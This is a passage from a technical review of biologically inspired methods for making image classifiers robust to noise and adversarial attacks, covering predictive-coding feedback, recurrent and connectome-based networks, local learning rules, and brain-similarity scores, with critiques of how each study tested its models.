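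Feedback could help with a perturbed image. If fog hides one edge of a bus, for example, higher areas may already have enough evidence to recognise the bus, and can then help lower areas interpret the hidden edge. Some of the experiments on people and monkeys described earlier probably missed much of this process, because they interrupted the brain's later processing or stopped recording before it.

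Recurrence makes it harder to compare networks fairly. A recurrent network does more computation on each image than its feedforward counterpart, and the extra computation alone might raise accuracy. An attacker also has to backpropagate through every cycle, and long chains of computation can mask gradients.

### Predictive coding, step by step

Most of these experiments draw on *predictive coding*, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. In a layered network it works like this:

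1. The image passes forward through the network once, which gives every layer an initial activity.
2. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the lowest layer predicts the pixels.
3. The difference between the prediction and the actual activity is the prediction error.
4. Each layer changes its activity to reduce the errors.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, wrote this as an update rule for ordinary CNNs. If eₙ is the activity of layer n and t counts the cycles, then

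eₙ(t+1) = β · Wᶠeₙ₋₁(t+1) + λ · dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) · eₙ(t) − α · ∇Eₙ₋₁(t)

The first term is the feedforward input from the layer below, passed through the forward weights Wᶠ. The second is feedback, where dₙ is the layer above's prediction of layer n's activity. The third is memory, which keeps part of the layer's previous activity. The last term corrects errors. It uses the gradient of Eₙ₋₁, the mean squared error in layer n's prediction of the layer below, to adjust layer n's activity so that the prediction fits better. By default β is 0.8, λ is 0.1 and α is 0.01. The weights stay fixed while the activities change.

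Suppose a unit would have an activity of 1.0 on a clean image, but noise raises its feedforward input to 1.5. The layer above still predicts 1.0. Leaving out error correction, the first cycle gives

0.8 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.45

and further cycles bring the activity to 1.44. Feedback has removed about a ninth of the disturbance. If feedback had the same weight as the feedforward input, it would remove half. In a real network the corrections can also build up, because a cleaner lower layer sends cleaner input upwards.

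But if the perturbation has already changed the higher layer's prediction to 2.0, the unit settles at 1.56 and the disturbance grows. Feedback therefore helps only when the higher layers are less disturbed than the lower ones. This is plausible for random noise, which partly cancels out as it passes through the layers, but less so for an adversarial perturbation, which is designed to grow.

### Adding feedback to a trained network

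Choksi and colleagues added these loops to two CNNs already trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. They froze the forward weights and trained only the feedback weights to reconstruct each layer's activity from the layer above, using clean images without labels. Before the first cycle, each network therefore produced the same outputs as the original CNN.

When Choksi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, both networks became more accurate from cycle to cycle, and they lost only a little accuracy on clean images. The reconstructed image moved closer to the clean one, and the activity of every layer moved closer to the activity the clean image produced, although the feedback had never been trained to remove noise. On ImageNet-C, the default settings helped with several kinds of noise, including Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

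*Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain* reports a similar pattern in the task of finding the points where a hand could grasp an object. Fifteen cycles improved accuracy at every level of Gaussian noise but slightly reduced it without noise.

Both comparisons use the network's own first pass as the baseline, so the version with feedback gets more computation. Each cycle takes roughly as much as another forward pass, plus the work of making predictions. Extra computation alone can't explain the results, because running a frozen feedforward network again would give the same answer. But the same amount of computation could run a larger CNN or average the answers of several, and these comparisons don't show whether feedback would do better than either.

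A network can also gain from feedback without becoming more robust. In *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025), part of the network's output returns to the input, where it joins the image for the next pass. The network makes five passes, and each changes its state less than the one before, so the state settles. With a time constant of 1, the weights on the five changes are 1, 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.02.

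They trained ResNet-18s with and without this loop on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, and averaged five runs:

| | Without noise | Strongest Gaussian noise | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 36.3% | 26.0% | 72% |
| With feedback | 41.8% | 27.8% | 66% |

Calhas and Oliveira interpret this as greater robustness, since the feedback network was more accurate at every noise level. But its lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8 as the noise increased, so noise reduced its accuracy more than the feedforward network's. The feedback network was better at classifying images in general, perhaps because it made five passes. The training images for each noise level also contained noise, so the experiment doesn't test either network on a perturbation that was absent from its training.

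### Feedback against error correction

The update rule has two parts specific to predictive coding: the feedback from above and the correction of errors in predicting the layer below. Alamia, Choksi and colleagues tested them separately in *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (2021). They trained a CNN with three convolutional layers on clean CIFAR-10 images, then froze its weights and optimised only the coefficients that balance the update rule's terms. They repeated this for three strengths each of Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise.

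The optimiser gave more weight to both feedback and error correction as the noise got stronger. When Alamia and colleagues removed the feedback, accuracy fell at higher noise levels, especially with Gaussian noise. They found the same growing reliance on feedback in a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100-C and an EfficientNetB0 on noisy ImageNet images. In these deeper networks, the effect was strongest in the lower layers, which fits the idea that feedback helps where activity is noisier than the prediction.

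Alamia and colleagues also compared the small predictive coding network with four feedforward CNNs. One had the same forward layers, and the others had larger filters, more channels or more layers. The predictive coding network beat all four at every noise level, so its few extra parameters don't explain its advantage. However, they had tuned its coefficients on noisy images but trained the feedforward networks only on clean ones. There were only a few coefficients, but they controlled how strongly the input influenced the network, which is what needs to change when the input is noisy. A fairer control would tune a few numbers in each feedforward network on the same noise, such as one scaling factor per layer.

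The adversarial tests avoid this problem because Alamia and colleagues set the coefficients by hand. They unrolled the network into ten steps so that gradients could pass through all of them, then attacked it with PGD and a closely related method. They measured the median size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. Fooling networks with strong feedback took larger perturbations than fooling the feedforward version. Error correction alone gave no protection, and adding it to a network with feedback made that network slightly less robust.

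Alamia and colleagues suggest that prediction errors emphasise the perturbation. The lowest layer predicts the image it receives, including the perturbation, so reducing the error means representing the perturbation more accurately. Feedback, by contrast, moves the activity towards what the higher layers predict.

Running the attack through all ten steps was the right procedure, but it doesn't rule out gradient masking. Both attacks follow the same kind of gradient, so if the chain of computation obscured that gradient enough to weaken one attack, it would probably weaken the other too. An attack that doesn't use gradients, or one transferred from the feedforward version, would be a useful check.

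### When the full attack is the weaker one

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, did compare attacks on different parts of the loop. Their network, CNN-F, first makes an ordinary forward pass and arrives at a provisional label. It also records which units were active and which value won in each max-pooling patch. A feedback network then works downwards from the label scores, using these records to generate the features that such an object should have produced. If h is the current set of features and g the generated set, the next pass starts from

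h + η · (g − h)

where η sets how far the features move towards the generated ones. The cycle repeats until the label and the features agree, or until a fixed number of iterations.

Huang and colleagues trained a small CNN with feedback (CNN-F) on clean Fashion-MNIST images, using up to five feedback iterations. It was more accurate than an ordinary CNN under FGSM and 40-step PGD attacks, and the gains were larger at larger perturbation sizes (ε). Training with more iterations increased robustness, and a network trained with five iterations corrected some of its early mistakes in later iterations. Adding feedback to adversarially trained CNNs also made them more robust on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

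Huang and colleagues attacked CNN-F in two ways. One attack used the gradient of the first forward pass only, and the other used the gradient of the final output through all the iterations. The second attack was weaker, even though its gradient covered the whole defence. They attribute this to the length of the unrolled network and the approximations needed for non-differentiable operations. They sensibly reported accuracy under the stronger attack, but its gradient left out the feedback being tested. An attack through all the iterations that overcame the length and approximation problems might do more damage than either, so CNN-F's true robustness could be well below its accuracy under PGD.

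CNN-F made several passes, compared with one for the baseline CNN. It was also trained to reconstruct its own features while learning to classify, and the reconstruction objective could improve robustness even without feedback at test time.

Some defences based on predictive coding have not been tested against attacks on the feedback loop. In *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024) used a small predictive coding network to alter each image before an ordinary classifier saw it. On handwritten digits with perturbations that had fooled a CNN every time, the CNN classified 84% correctly after the predictive coding network had altered them. But they computed those perturbations on the classifier alone, much as Yue and colleagues first did with their model of gap junctions. They also used only digits that the predictive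 coding network could already classify, which was about 74% of them. On CIFAR-10, the predictive coding network's accuracy was only 22.6%.

### Feedback with random deactivation

All these experiments changed other things besides the feedback. Greco, D'Alessandro and colleagues designed a better-controlled comparison in *Sensory Robustness through Top-Down Feedback and Neural Stochasticity in Recurrent Vision Models* (2025; published in *Patterns* in October 2026). They point out that many earlier studies added lateral connections and top-down feedback together, and that most trained only one network of each kind, although networks can differ a lot depending on their random starting weights.

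Their networks had three convolutional layers, each with lateral connections, and processed each image for ten steps. Half of the networks also had feedback from the third layer to the first, where another convolution mixed it with the input from the image. The networks learned how to mix the two signals and had no built-in prediction errors.

The feedback networks had 64, 128 and 256 channels in their three layers, and 1.59 million parameters. Greco and colleagues gave the networks without feedback 80, 160 and 288 channels, which brought them to a similar total of 1.57 million. Both kinds ran for the same number of steps, so the feedback networks had no advantage from extra passes.

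They trained half of each kind with *dropout*, which silences units at random during training, here with a probability of 0.5 per unit at every step. Dropout is a common way to stop a network from memorising its training data, but here it also stood in for the variability of real neurons. This gave four types of network, with ten networks of each type, all trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. All four reached about 70% accuracy on clean images, slightly less with feedback than without.

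Greco and colleagues then added strong Gaussian noise (a standard deviation of 0.8, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1) to between 5% and 95% of the pixels. They also tested FGSM perturbations with ε from 0.01 to 0.05. The effect of feedback depended on dropout:

| Perturbation | Effect of feedback without dropout | Effect of feedback with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Less accurate | More accurate, and the best of the four types |
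| FGSM from another network | More accurate at large ε | More accurate, and the best of the four types |

idw's *Brain research* (2026), the press release for the study, summarises this as feedback alone providing little benefit, and quotes Greco as saying that the team had expected feedback to be enough. For noise, that is a fair summary and if anything too kind to feedback. For the FGSM images, feedback alone did help when the perturbations were large.

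The FGSM test was easy because Greco and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separate two-layer CNN, without using the recurrent networks' gradients. At ε = 0.05, or about 13/255, all four types still classified roughly a third or more of the inputs correctly. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, white-box FGSM with a smaller ε did much more damage to an ordinary VGG5. Greco and colleagues' results show how well perturbations computed on one small CNN transfer to each type of network. An attack using gradients through all ten recurrent steps could change the ranking.

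In the noise test, Greco and colleagues drew new noise at every step, so a network could remove some of it by averaging over time. Averaging ten independent draws reduces the noise by a factor of about three. All four types of network could do this through their lateral connections, so it doesn't make the comparison unfair, but feedback may have helped only by making the averaging more effective. Averaging wouldn't help with a noisy photograph, where the noise is the same at every step.

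The published version of *Feedback Needs Noise* (Maier, 2026) adds experiments on CIFAR-100 with noise on 95% of the pixels. Networks with both feedback and dropout improved from step to step, while networks trained without dropout stayed close to chance, with or without feedback. Silencing units during testing as well made every network less accurate, so dropout helps by changing how the networks learn, and they need no randomness when they classify an image.

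The other control matters more for the biological interpretation. When Greco and colleagues replaced dropout with Gaussian noise on the units' activity, the networks were less robust and feedback gave no advantage. Real neurons' firing rates vary from trial to trial, which is arguably closer to Gaussian noise than to switching half the neurons off. As Maier notes, the effect is specific to dropout, so it isn't good evidence that feedback in the brain works together with neural variability.

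Greco and colleagues propose that dropout stops units from depending on particular other units, which spreads information about the object across many units, and that feedback then keeps the population's activity stable. They estimated how many independent directions the first layer's activity varied in. In networks with both dropout and feedback, mixing in the feedback reduced that number for clean, noisy and attacked images, but in networks without dropout it did so only for noisy images. This fits their explanation, but a more compact pattern of activity could also be a by-product of whatever makes the networks robust.

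This finding may explain why earlier attempts to add feedback gave mixed results. Feedback of a different design also had a small effect in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, which modelled how the brain combines sight and sound. In their assessment of the paper, the editors called the benefits for learning and robustness "modest but meaningful".

### A network wired like a fly's visual system

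If a general idea such as feedback isn't enough, the exact wiring may matter. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia et al., November 2026) tested this with FlyNet, a recurrent network based on the fruit fly's *connectome*, the map of connections between its neurons. FlyNet has 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections, but only 734 parameters to learn, because the connectome fixes which neurons connect and how. It is a weak test of top-down feedback, since the part of the fly's brain it models mostly passes signals forwards, but a good test of whether copying biological wiring helps.

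The task was to predict whether an approaching object would hit or miss the observer. All the networks had first learned to estimate motion in video, and a small classifier then made this prediction from their activity. The baselines included several CNNs and RAFT, a standard recurrent network for estimating motion. The most informative controls were two recurrent networks with the same types of neuron and the same equations as FlyNet, but without its detailed wiring. One had 7.51 million connections, and the other had been pruned to 1.51 million, the same number as FlyNet.

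Garcia-Duran and colleagues attacked the network by altering the object's texture so that it would predict a miss when the object was going to hit. They computed gradients through both the network and the rendering software, and used 100 steps of PGD. FlyNet tolerated flicker, fog and noise, but its accuracy collapsed under attack. The two controls were more robust than FlyNet to almost every perturbation tested. FlyNet's advantage was its efficiency. It needed up to 100,000 times less computation than RAFT, and it was more robust to common video corruptions for the amount of computation it used.

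Running RAFT for more recurrent cycles made it more robust to white-box attacks, although more cycles also mean more computation and a longer path for the attacker's gradient.

The reason for FlyNet's failure may apply to real flies. A fly detects motion by comparing the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. For an inner point i and an outer point j, the comparison is

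Cᵢ(t − τ) · Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) · Cᵢ(t)

where C is brightness relative to the average and τ is a short delay. If a dark edge moves outwards from i to j, the first product multiplies two negative numbers, and the positive result signals an approaching object. If the object turns from dark to bright on the way, the product becomes negative and signals motion in the opposite direction. This is the *reverse-phi* illusion, which makes people, monkeys and flies see motion backwards.

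The adversarial textures reversed the same signal. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also made FlyNet fail with textures they designed, without using the network, to reverse this comparison. FlyNet seems to have copied one of the fly's weaknesses along with its wiring. Experimenters could test this by showing the same textures to live flies and checking whether they also fail to notice a collision.

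## Local learning rules in place of backpropagation

Almost every network described so far learned by backpropagation, whatever biological features its designers had added. If backpropagation makes networks fragile, a different learning rule might prevent the problem instead of repairing it afterwards.

The brain probably can't run backpropagation in its textbook form. Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues list the main obstacles in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022). Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, but synapses work in only one direction, and nobody knows how a separate return path could copy their strengths (the *weight transport* problem). Each weight update also depends on an error calculated later at the output, not just on the activity of the two neurons that the weight connects.

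### Hebbian learning with competition

*Hebbian* rules use no error signal. They strengthen a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. On their own, these rules would make many neurons learn the same feature, so modellers usually add competition. In a *winner-take-all* layer, the neuron that responds most strongly suppresses the others, and only the winner learns. In a soft version, every neuron learns in proportion to how well it competes.

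Moraitis, Toichkin and colleagues (2021), in *SoftHebb*, built a network of the soft kind. Leaving out a bias term for each neuron, it does three things with each image:

1. Match the image to each neuron's weights: uₖ = Σᵢ wᵢₖ xᵢ
2. Let the neurons compete: yₖ = b^uₖ / Σₗ b^uₗ
3. Update the weights: Δwᵢₖ = η · yₖ · (xᵢ − uₖ wᵢₖ)

Here xᵢ is a pixel of an image scaled to length 1, wᵢₖ is the weight from that pixel to neuron k, and η is the learning rate. The second step is a *softmax*, which turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. A larger base b gives the best match a larger share. The update is local because it uses only the pixel, the weight and the neuron's own activity.

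For example, two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) receive a two-pixel image, (0.8, 0.6). Their matches are 0.8 and 0.6. With b = 1000, the first neuron gets 80% of the activity and the second 20%. If η is 0.1, the first neuron's weights change to (1, 0.048) and the second's to (0.016, 1). Both weight vectors turn towards the image, but the first turns three times as far. Over many images, each neuron's weights settle at length 1 and point towards the average of the images it tends to win, so the neuron becomes a template.

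The rule learns the templates without labels. To classify images, Moraitis and colleagues froze the templates and trained a linear classifier on top of them with labels and gradient descent, so classification errors never changed the templates.

### SoftHebb under noise and attack

A SoftHebb layer of 2,000 neurons reached 97.8% clean accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, while a network of the same size trained by backpropagation reached 98.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, SoftHebb reached 87.5% and backpropagation 90.6%.

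SoftHebb was considerably more robust to Gaussian noise than the backpropagation network on both datasets. The adversarial attack was PGD with 200 steps and five random starts. On digits, it reduced the backpropagation network's accuracy to about 50% at ε = 16/255 and to zero by ε = 64/255, where SoftHebb's accuracy was still about 50%. The one-point gap in clean accuracy can't explain such a large difference.

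A template layer might be robust however it learned its templates, so Moraitis and colleagues also tried two standard methods that need no labels. K-means sorts images into clusters and stores each cluster's average. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the patterns along which images vary most. A further control used backpropagation but replaced the usual ReLU units with SoftHebb's softmax. SoftHebb was more robust than all three:

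| First layer | Activation | Hidden units | Clean accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | Softmax | 2,000 | 97.8% |
| Backpropagation | Softmax | 2,000 | 94.4% |
| SoftHebb | Softmax | 100 | 91.1% |
| K-means | ReLU | 100 | 90.6% |
| PCA | ReLU | 100 | 82.7% |

These controls are better than those for most brain-inspired defences, but the comparison with K-means, the closest relative of SoftHebb, is confounded. The K-means network reached only 53.6% accuracy with a softmax, so Moraitis and colleagues switched it to ReLU. It then differed from SoftHebb in both its activation function and its learning rule, and either could explain the gap. They also note that an untrained random layer classifies digits well, but they didn't include one in the robustness tests.

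A masked gradient seems unlikely to explain why the attack failed. A softmax with a very large base would be almost flat nearly everywhere, like a saturated sigmoid. But with a base of 1000, a neuron whose match is 0.1 better gets only twice the activity, so the gradient should be usable. The gain under Gaussian noise doesn't depend on gradients. Moraitis and colleagues also point out that strong attacks on SoftHebb visibly change the digit, for example turning a 4 into something like a 0. That is weaker evidence, because attacks on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution network also produced recognisable changes, and most of that network's apparent robustness was not real. An attack transferred from another network would have been a useful additional test.

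The advantage on digits is therefore probably real, but digits suit templates unusually well. Images of the same digit overlap pixel by pixel, while two photographs of dogs may overlap very little. On CIFAR-10, Moraitis and colleagues' single layer reached only about 50% clean accuracy. Journé and colleagues later stacked convolutional SoftHebb layers and reached 80.3%, against 84.0% for backpropagation at the same depth. Their best result on ImageNet was 27.3%. The robustness result comes from a network with one hidden layer. Deeper networks that combine small local features may not be as robust, because an attacker no longer has to make the whole image resemble a different template.

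### Sending errors back through different weights

Other rules keep the error signal but change its route. In backpropagation, the error δ at layer l is

δₗ = (Wᵀ δₗ₊₁) ∘ f′(aₗ)

W holds the weights from layer l to the next layer, ᵀ means the signal travels backwards through them, f′(aₗ) is the slope of each unit's activation function, and ∘ means multiplication unit by unit. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at one end and the activity at the other.

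*Feedback alignment* replaces Wᵀ with a fixed random matrix B. During training, the forward weights gradually align with B, so the errors point in a roughly useful direction. *Sign-symmetry* keeps only the signs of the entries in Wᵀ and discards their magnitudes, which reduces weight transport but doesn't eliminate it.

Both rules can train a network, but they give a poor gradient for attacking one. In the simple classifier from the first section, an attacker who knows the signs of all 3,072 weights can move the score by 0.96. If the attacker relies on random feedback that matches only 60% of the signs, the wrong 40% cancel most of the effect and the score moves by 0.19.

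Knowing the sign of every weight would be enough for that classifier, but not for a deep network. Suppose a unit feeds two later units through weights of 0.9 and −0.1, and their errors are 1 and 2. The correct error for the first unit is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Sign-symmetry uses only the signs of the weights and gives 1 − 2 = −1, so an attack based on it pushes the unit in the wrong direction.

### Spiking networks trained by local rules

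Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *Toward Spiking Neural Network Local Learning Modules Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much this matters. They trained small spiking CNNs with backpropagation and with three rules that depart from it by increasing amounts:

| Training rule | How the error reaches a hidden layer | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Through the weights of every later layer | 74.5% |
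| Feedback alignment | Through random weights, layer by layer | 71.2% |
| Direct feedback alignment | Straight from the output, through one random matrix | 68.2% |
| Local errors | From a random readout attached to that layer | 63.2% |

The three alternatives lost a smaller share of their accuracy under FGSM than backpropagation did, especially on CIFAR-10, but their accuracy before the attack was also lower.

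But each attack had used the backward pass of the rule that trained the network. Lin and Sengupta tested how this affected the attack by replacing the true weights in the backward pass with random matrices, one layer after another. The attack got weaker with each replacement, up to four layers. With direct feedback alignment and local errors, the attacker's gradient includes the true weights of only the first layer.

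Lin and Sengupta's remedy, which they call a hybrid attack, copies the trained weights into a network with an ordinary backward pass and computes the perturbation there. It did more damage than the attacks based on the training rules, in both spiking and non-spiking networks. The copy has the same weights and forward pass as the original, so it is the same classifier. The hybrid attack is therefore a properly computed white-box attack, although Lin and Sengupta describe it as transfer from one model to another.

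Once training ends, the learning rule affects a network's output only through the weights it produced. Anyone who knows those weights can run backpropagation through the network, even if backpropagation is implausible in a brain. In their conclusion, Lin and Sengupta claim robustness for the local rules only against attacks that use the rules' own gradients.

Even the hybrid attack was fairly mild. It used a surrogate gradient for the spikes, and its PGD version took three steps of 0.07 (about 18/255), each larger than any ε listed for CIFAR-10. The attack could therefore jump between the limits of the allowed perturbation but not make the small corrections that usually make PGD stronger than FGSM. Because the attack was mild, the finding that spiking networks resisted it better than non-spiking ones also remains uncertain.

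### Fine-tuning with sign-symmetry

Berriche, Adjal and Baghdadi (2025), in *Sign-Symmetry Learning Rules are Robust Fine-Tuners*, tried to avoid the low accuracy of biological rules by using them only for fine-tuning. They took AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18 models pretrained on ImageNet with backpropagation, and fine-tuned all the weights with one of three forms of sign-symmetry. The first used only the signs. The second multiplied the signs by random magnitudes that stayed fixed throughout training, and the third redrew the magnitudes after every update.

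These networks lost accuracy much more slowly under FGSM and five-step PGD than networks fine-tuned by backpropagation, with gaps of up to 72 percentage points. Berriche and colleagues present this as robustness, but their explanation, that the approximate gradients hide the exact ones from the attacker, describes gradient masking.

Their black-box tests support the less favorable interpretation, since the sign-symmetry networks lost their advantage when the attacker no longer relied on the training rule's gradient. The tests used two attacks that need only the network's outputs, on three networks and three datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations, the networks fine-tuned by backpropagation kept 27% accuracy under one attack and 28% under the other, while the sign-symmetry networks kept between 21% and 29%.

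They also tested image retrieval, where a network turns each picture into a short binary code and finds pictures with similar codes. At ε = 0.5, the sign-symmetry networks still scored about 40% on ImageNet pictures, against 12% for backpropagation. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, could turn every picture the same flat grey and make retrieval impossible, so a score of 40% means that the attack was failing.

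The classification figures are also very uncertain. Nearly all are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each comes from a single batch of 32 images, although Berriche and colleagues report using 5,000 images per dataset for the attack tests. Such a small sample would explain how VGG16 scored 96.9% on ImageNet, far above the 75.6% of the newer ResNet50 in Dapello and colleagues' experiments. With 32 images, chance can easily move a result by nine points.

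Berriche and colleagues suggest that researchers develop attacks tailored to biologically plausible learning rules, but ordinary backpropagation through the trained weights would probably be enough to attack these networks.

### A smooth code

One possible explanation for SoftHebb's result on digits is the shape of the code that local learning produces. The idea comes from recordings by Stringer and colleagues (2019), which Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) summarise in *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*. Stringer's group showed mice thousands of images while recording about 10,000 neurons in V1, then applied PCA to the responses. The first component is the pattern of joint activity that varies most from image to image, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. The variance λₙ of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n, so the hundredth had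 about a tenth of the variance of the tenth.

Later components tend to encode finer differences between images. If they carry too much variance, two nearly identical images can produce very different responses. The rate at which variance must fall follows from a short calculation:

1. Suppose the stimulus has one dimension, such as the angle of a bar. The components are then waves in that angle, and the nth wave has a frequency roughly proportional to n.
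2. A tiny rotation changes a wave's value in proportion to its frequency, so the component's squared sensitivity is about n² · λₙ.
3. If λₙ = n^−α, the total is the sum of n^(2−α) over all n, which is finite only if α is greater than 3.
4. With d dimensions there are many more waves at each frequency, so the frequency of the nth wave grows only as n^(1/d). The total is then finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d.

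Natural images vary in many ways, so d is large and the limit is just above 1. The mouse's code therefore seems to carry about as much fine detail as it can without becoming infinitely sensitive.

The theorem describes a population whose size tends to infinity. A finite network with smooth activation functions always has finite sensitivity, but this doesn't guarantee robustness, because the sensitivity can still be high enough for a tiny perturbation to change the label.

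Nassar and colleagues tested the idea in artificial networks by adding a penalty that pushed the variance of the nth component towards 1/n for components after the tenth. They trained the networks on digits with backpropagation, so the experiment tests the spectrum separately from the learning rule. In a network with one hidden layer, the penalty clearly improved accuracy under FGSM and 40 steps of PGD.

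In the deeper networks Nassar and colleagues tested, imposing a 1/n spectrum on the last layer alone made a CNN more robust but made no difference in a fully connected network with three hidden layers. Forcing the second layer of the fully connected network to have equal variance in every direction made the network less robust, and a 1/n spectrum in the last layer didn't correct this. Applying the spectral penalty to all three layers did improve robustness.

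They also tried a non-biological control that directly reduces the network's sensitivity by penalising the loss's gradient with respect to the image. This simpler penalty made networks more robust to attack than the 1/n penalty did, even though their spectra were not 1/n. So a 1/n spectrum can help, but a network can be robust without it. The two penalties performed more similarly against white noise, and the 1/n penalty did better there in the CNN.

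### Spectra from local learning

In *Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness*, Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues (2024) found that competitive local learning can produce power-law spectra without explicitly enforcing them. They used an older rule by Krotov and Hopfield that resembles SoftHebb's but has harder competition. The winning neuron's weights move towards the image, one runner-up's weights move away from it, and the other neurons' weights don't change.

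On CIFAR-10, they first had to remove neurons whose weights still looked like random noise after training. With those neurons included, the spectrum dropped sharply after the first two components. They then estimated the exponent by fitting a straight line to the middle of the spectrum on logarithmic axes. They acknowledge that a spectrum that looks straight isn't enough to establish a power law, and that significance tests don't help much because variances sorted in descending order always slope downwards. The result connects local learning to the kind of code seen in V1, but by itself it doesn't show whether the code causes robustness.

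Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, measured both in the same networks. They trained one layer at a time and froze it before starting the next. Each layer had two goals: to let a fixed random readout identify the label, and to keep the ratio

(distance between images of different classes) / (distance between images of the same class)

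close to a target slightly above 1. The finished networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units. On MNIST and a small greyscale version of CIFAR-10, they were more robust to FGSM and Gaussian noise than a network trained end to end. Their variances followed a power law with two different exponents, a pattern that other researchers have also reported in mouse V1, and the later part fell faster than in the end-to-end network.

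This is local learning only in a loose sense. No error passes between layers, but each layer uses the labels and compares its responses to many different images, which a single synapse couldn't do. The gain could also come entirely from the objective of keeping classes apart, rather than from layerwise training. Training a network end to end with the same objective added at every layer would help distinguish these explanations. The one-step attack is weak, so gradient masking could explain some of the robustness to it, but the gain under Gaussian noise suggests that masking isn't the only cause.

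Even among locally trained networks, the spectrum is only loosely related to robustness. In *Relationship between manifold smoothness and adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (2020), which also trained each layer on its own errors, accuracy under Gaussian noise changed steadily with the spectrum's exponent, but accuracy under FGSM did not. Adversarial training moves the spectrum in the expected direction. According to *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, variance falls a little faster in adversarially trained ResNets than in ordinary ones, but still more slowly than in brain recordings.

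## Whether similarity to the brain predicts robustness

Spiking networks, V1 front ends and local learning rules each copy a specific feature of the brain. Other researchers score how closely a whole network resembles the brain, without assuming which feature matters, and check whether networks with higher scores are more robust. Some also train networks to match brain recordings, which is a better test of whether the resemblance causes the robustness.

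### Scoring similarity

The usual neural score measures how well a network's activity predicts recordings from an animal. Researchers show the same images to both, then do the following for each recorded neuron:

1. Choose a layer of the network and collect its activity for every image.
2. Using some of the images, find the weighted sum of that activity that best matches the neuron's responses.
3. Use this weighted sum to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images.
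4. Correlate the predictions with the recorded responses, and adjust the result for noise in the recording.

The adjustment matters because neural responses are so variable. In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues used recordings of 166 V1 neurons from two macaques. The median neuron's reliability, which is the correlation between repeated measurements of its responses, was 0.43. Even a perfect model's predictions would correlate with such a neuron's measured responses at only √0.43, or about 0.65.

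Fitting a weighted sum can also give a high score to a layer that differs greatly from the brain, since the weights can compensate for the differences. *Representational similarity analysis* can avoid the fitting by comparing pairs of images. If an animal's neurons respond similarly to two images, a brain-like layer should too. The score measures how well the layer's pairwise similarities agree with those of the neurons.

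Behavioural scores compare a network's answers with people's, for example with the error consistency κ described earlier. Brain-Score, a public library of benchmarks, has neural and behavioural tests. It also has "engineering" tests, which mostly measure accuracy on datasets such as ImageNet-C.

### The correlation with V1

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues reported that networks that predicted V1 responses better were more robust to small white-box attacks. Kong and colleagues confirmed this with different recordings and a slightly different set of networks. Across 40 networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation between V1 score and accuracy under attack was 0.77, so the score accounted for about 60% of the variation in accuracy.

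However, 14 of the 40 networks used adversarial training or a similar defence. When Kong and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture, the adversarially trained ones predicted V1 better than the ordinary ones. If adversarial training raises both robustness and the V1 score, the two will be correlated even if resembling V1 does not improve robustness. The correlation among only the 26 networks without such defences would be more informative.

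### A test of 144 networks

Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, looked for the relationship in a larger and more varied set. They took 144 networks from Brain-Score, with scores on 105 benchmarks, and attacked them with AutoAttack at three small L∞ limits. The table shows how much of the variation in robust accuracy each average score explained:

| Average score | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 0.5/255 | ε = 1/255 |
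|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The neural average explained far less than the 60% that V1 prediction explained in Kong and colleagues' networks. At the two smaller limits, the best predictor was the engineering average, which mostly doesn't measure similarity to brains. None of the three averages was a statistically significant predictor at ε = 1/255.

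The average for the neural benchmarks combined positive and negative correlations with robustness. At the largest ε, the strongest positive neural correlation was for predicting responses to natural textures in V2, the area after V1. At smaller ε, the strongest were for predicting responses in the later areas V4 and IT. Benchmarks based on human brain scans tended to have the most negative correlations. Many behavioural benchmarks also had negative correlations at the two larger values of ε. The engineering benchmarks whose correlations remained strongest at the largest ε measured whether a network classifies an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else, as people usually do.

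Hoak and colleagues describe some individual benchmarks as strong predictors, but the colour scale of their chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests modest correlations. They calculated 315 correlations (105 benchmarks at three limits), so about 16 would pass the usual 5% significance test even if none of the relationships were real. The pattern for shape and texture is plausible, but it needs confirming on networks other than those in which it was found.

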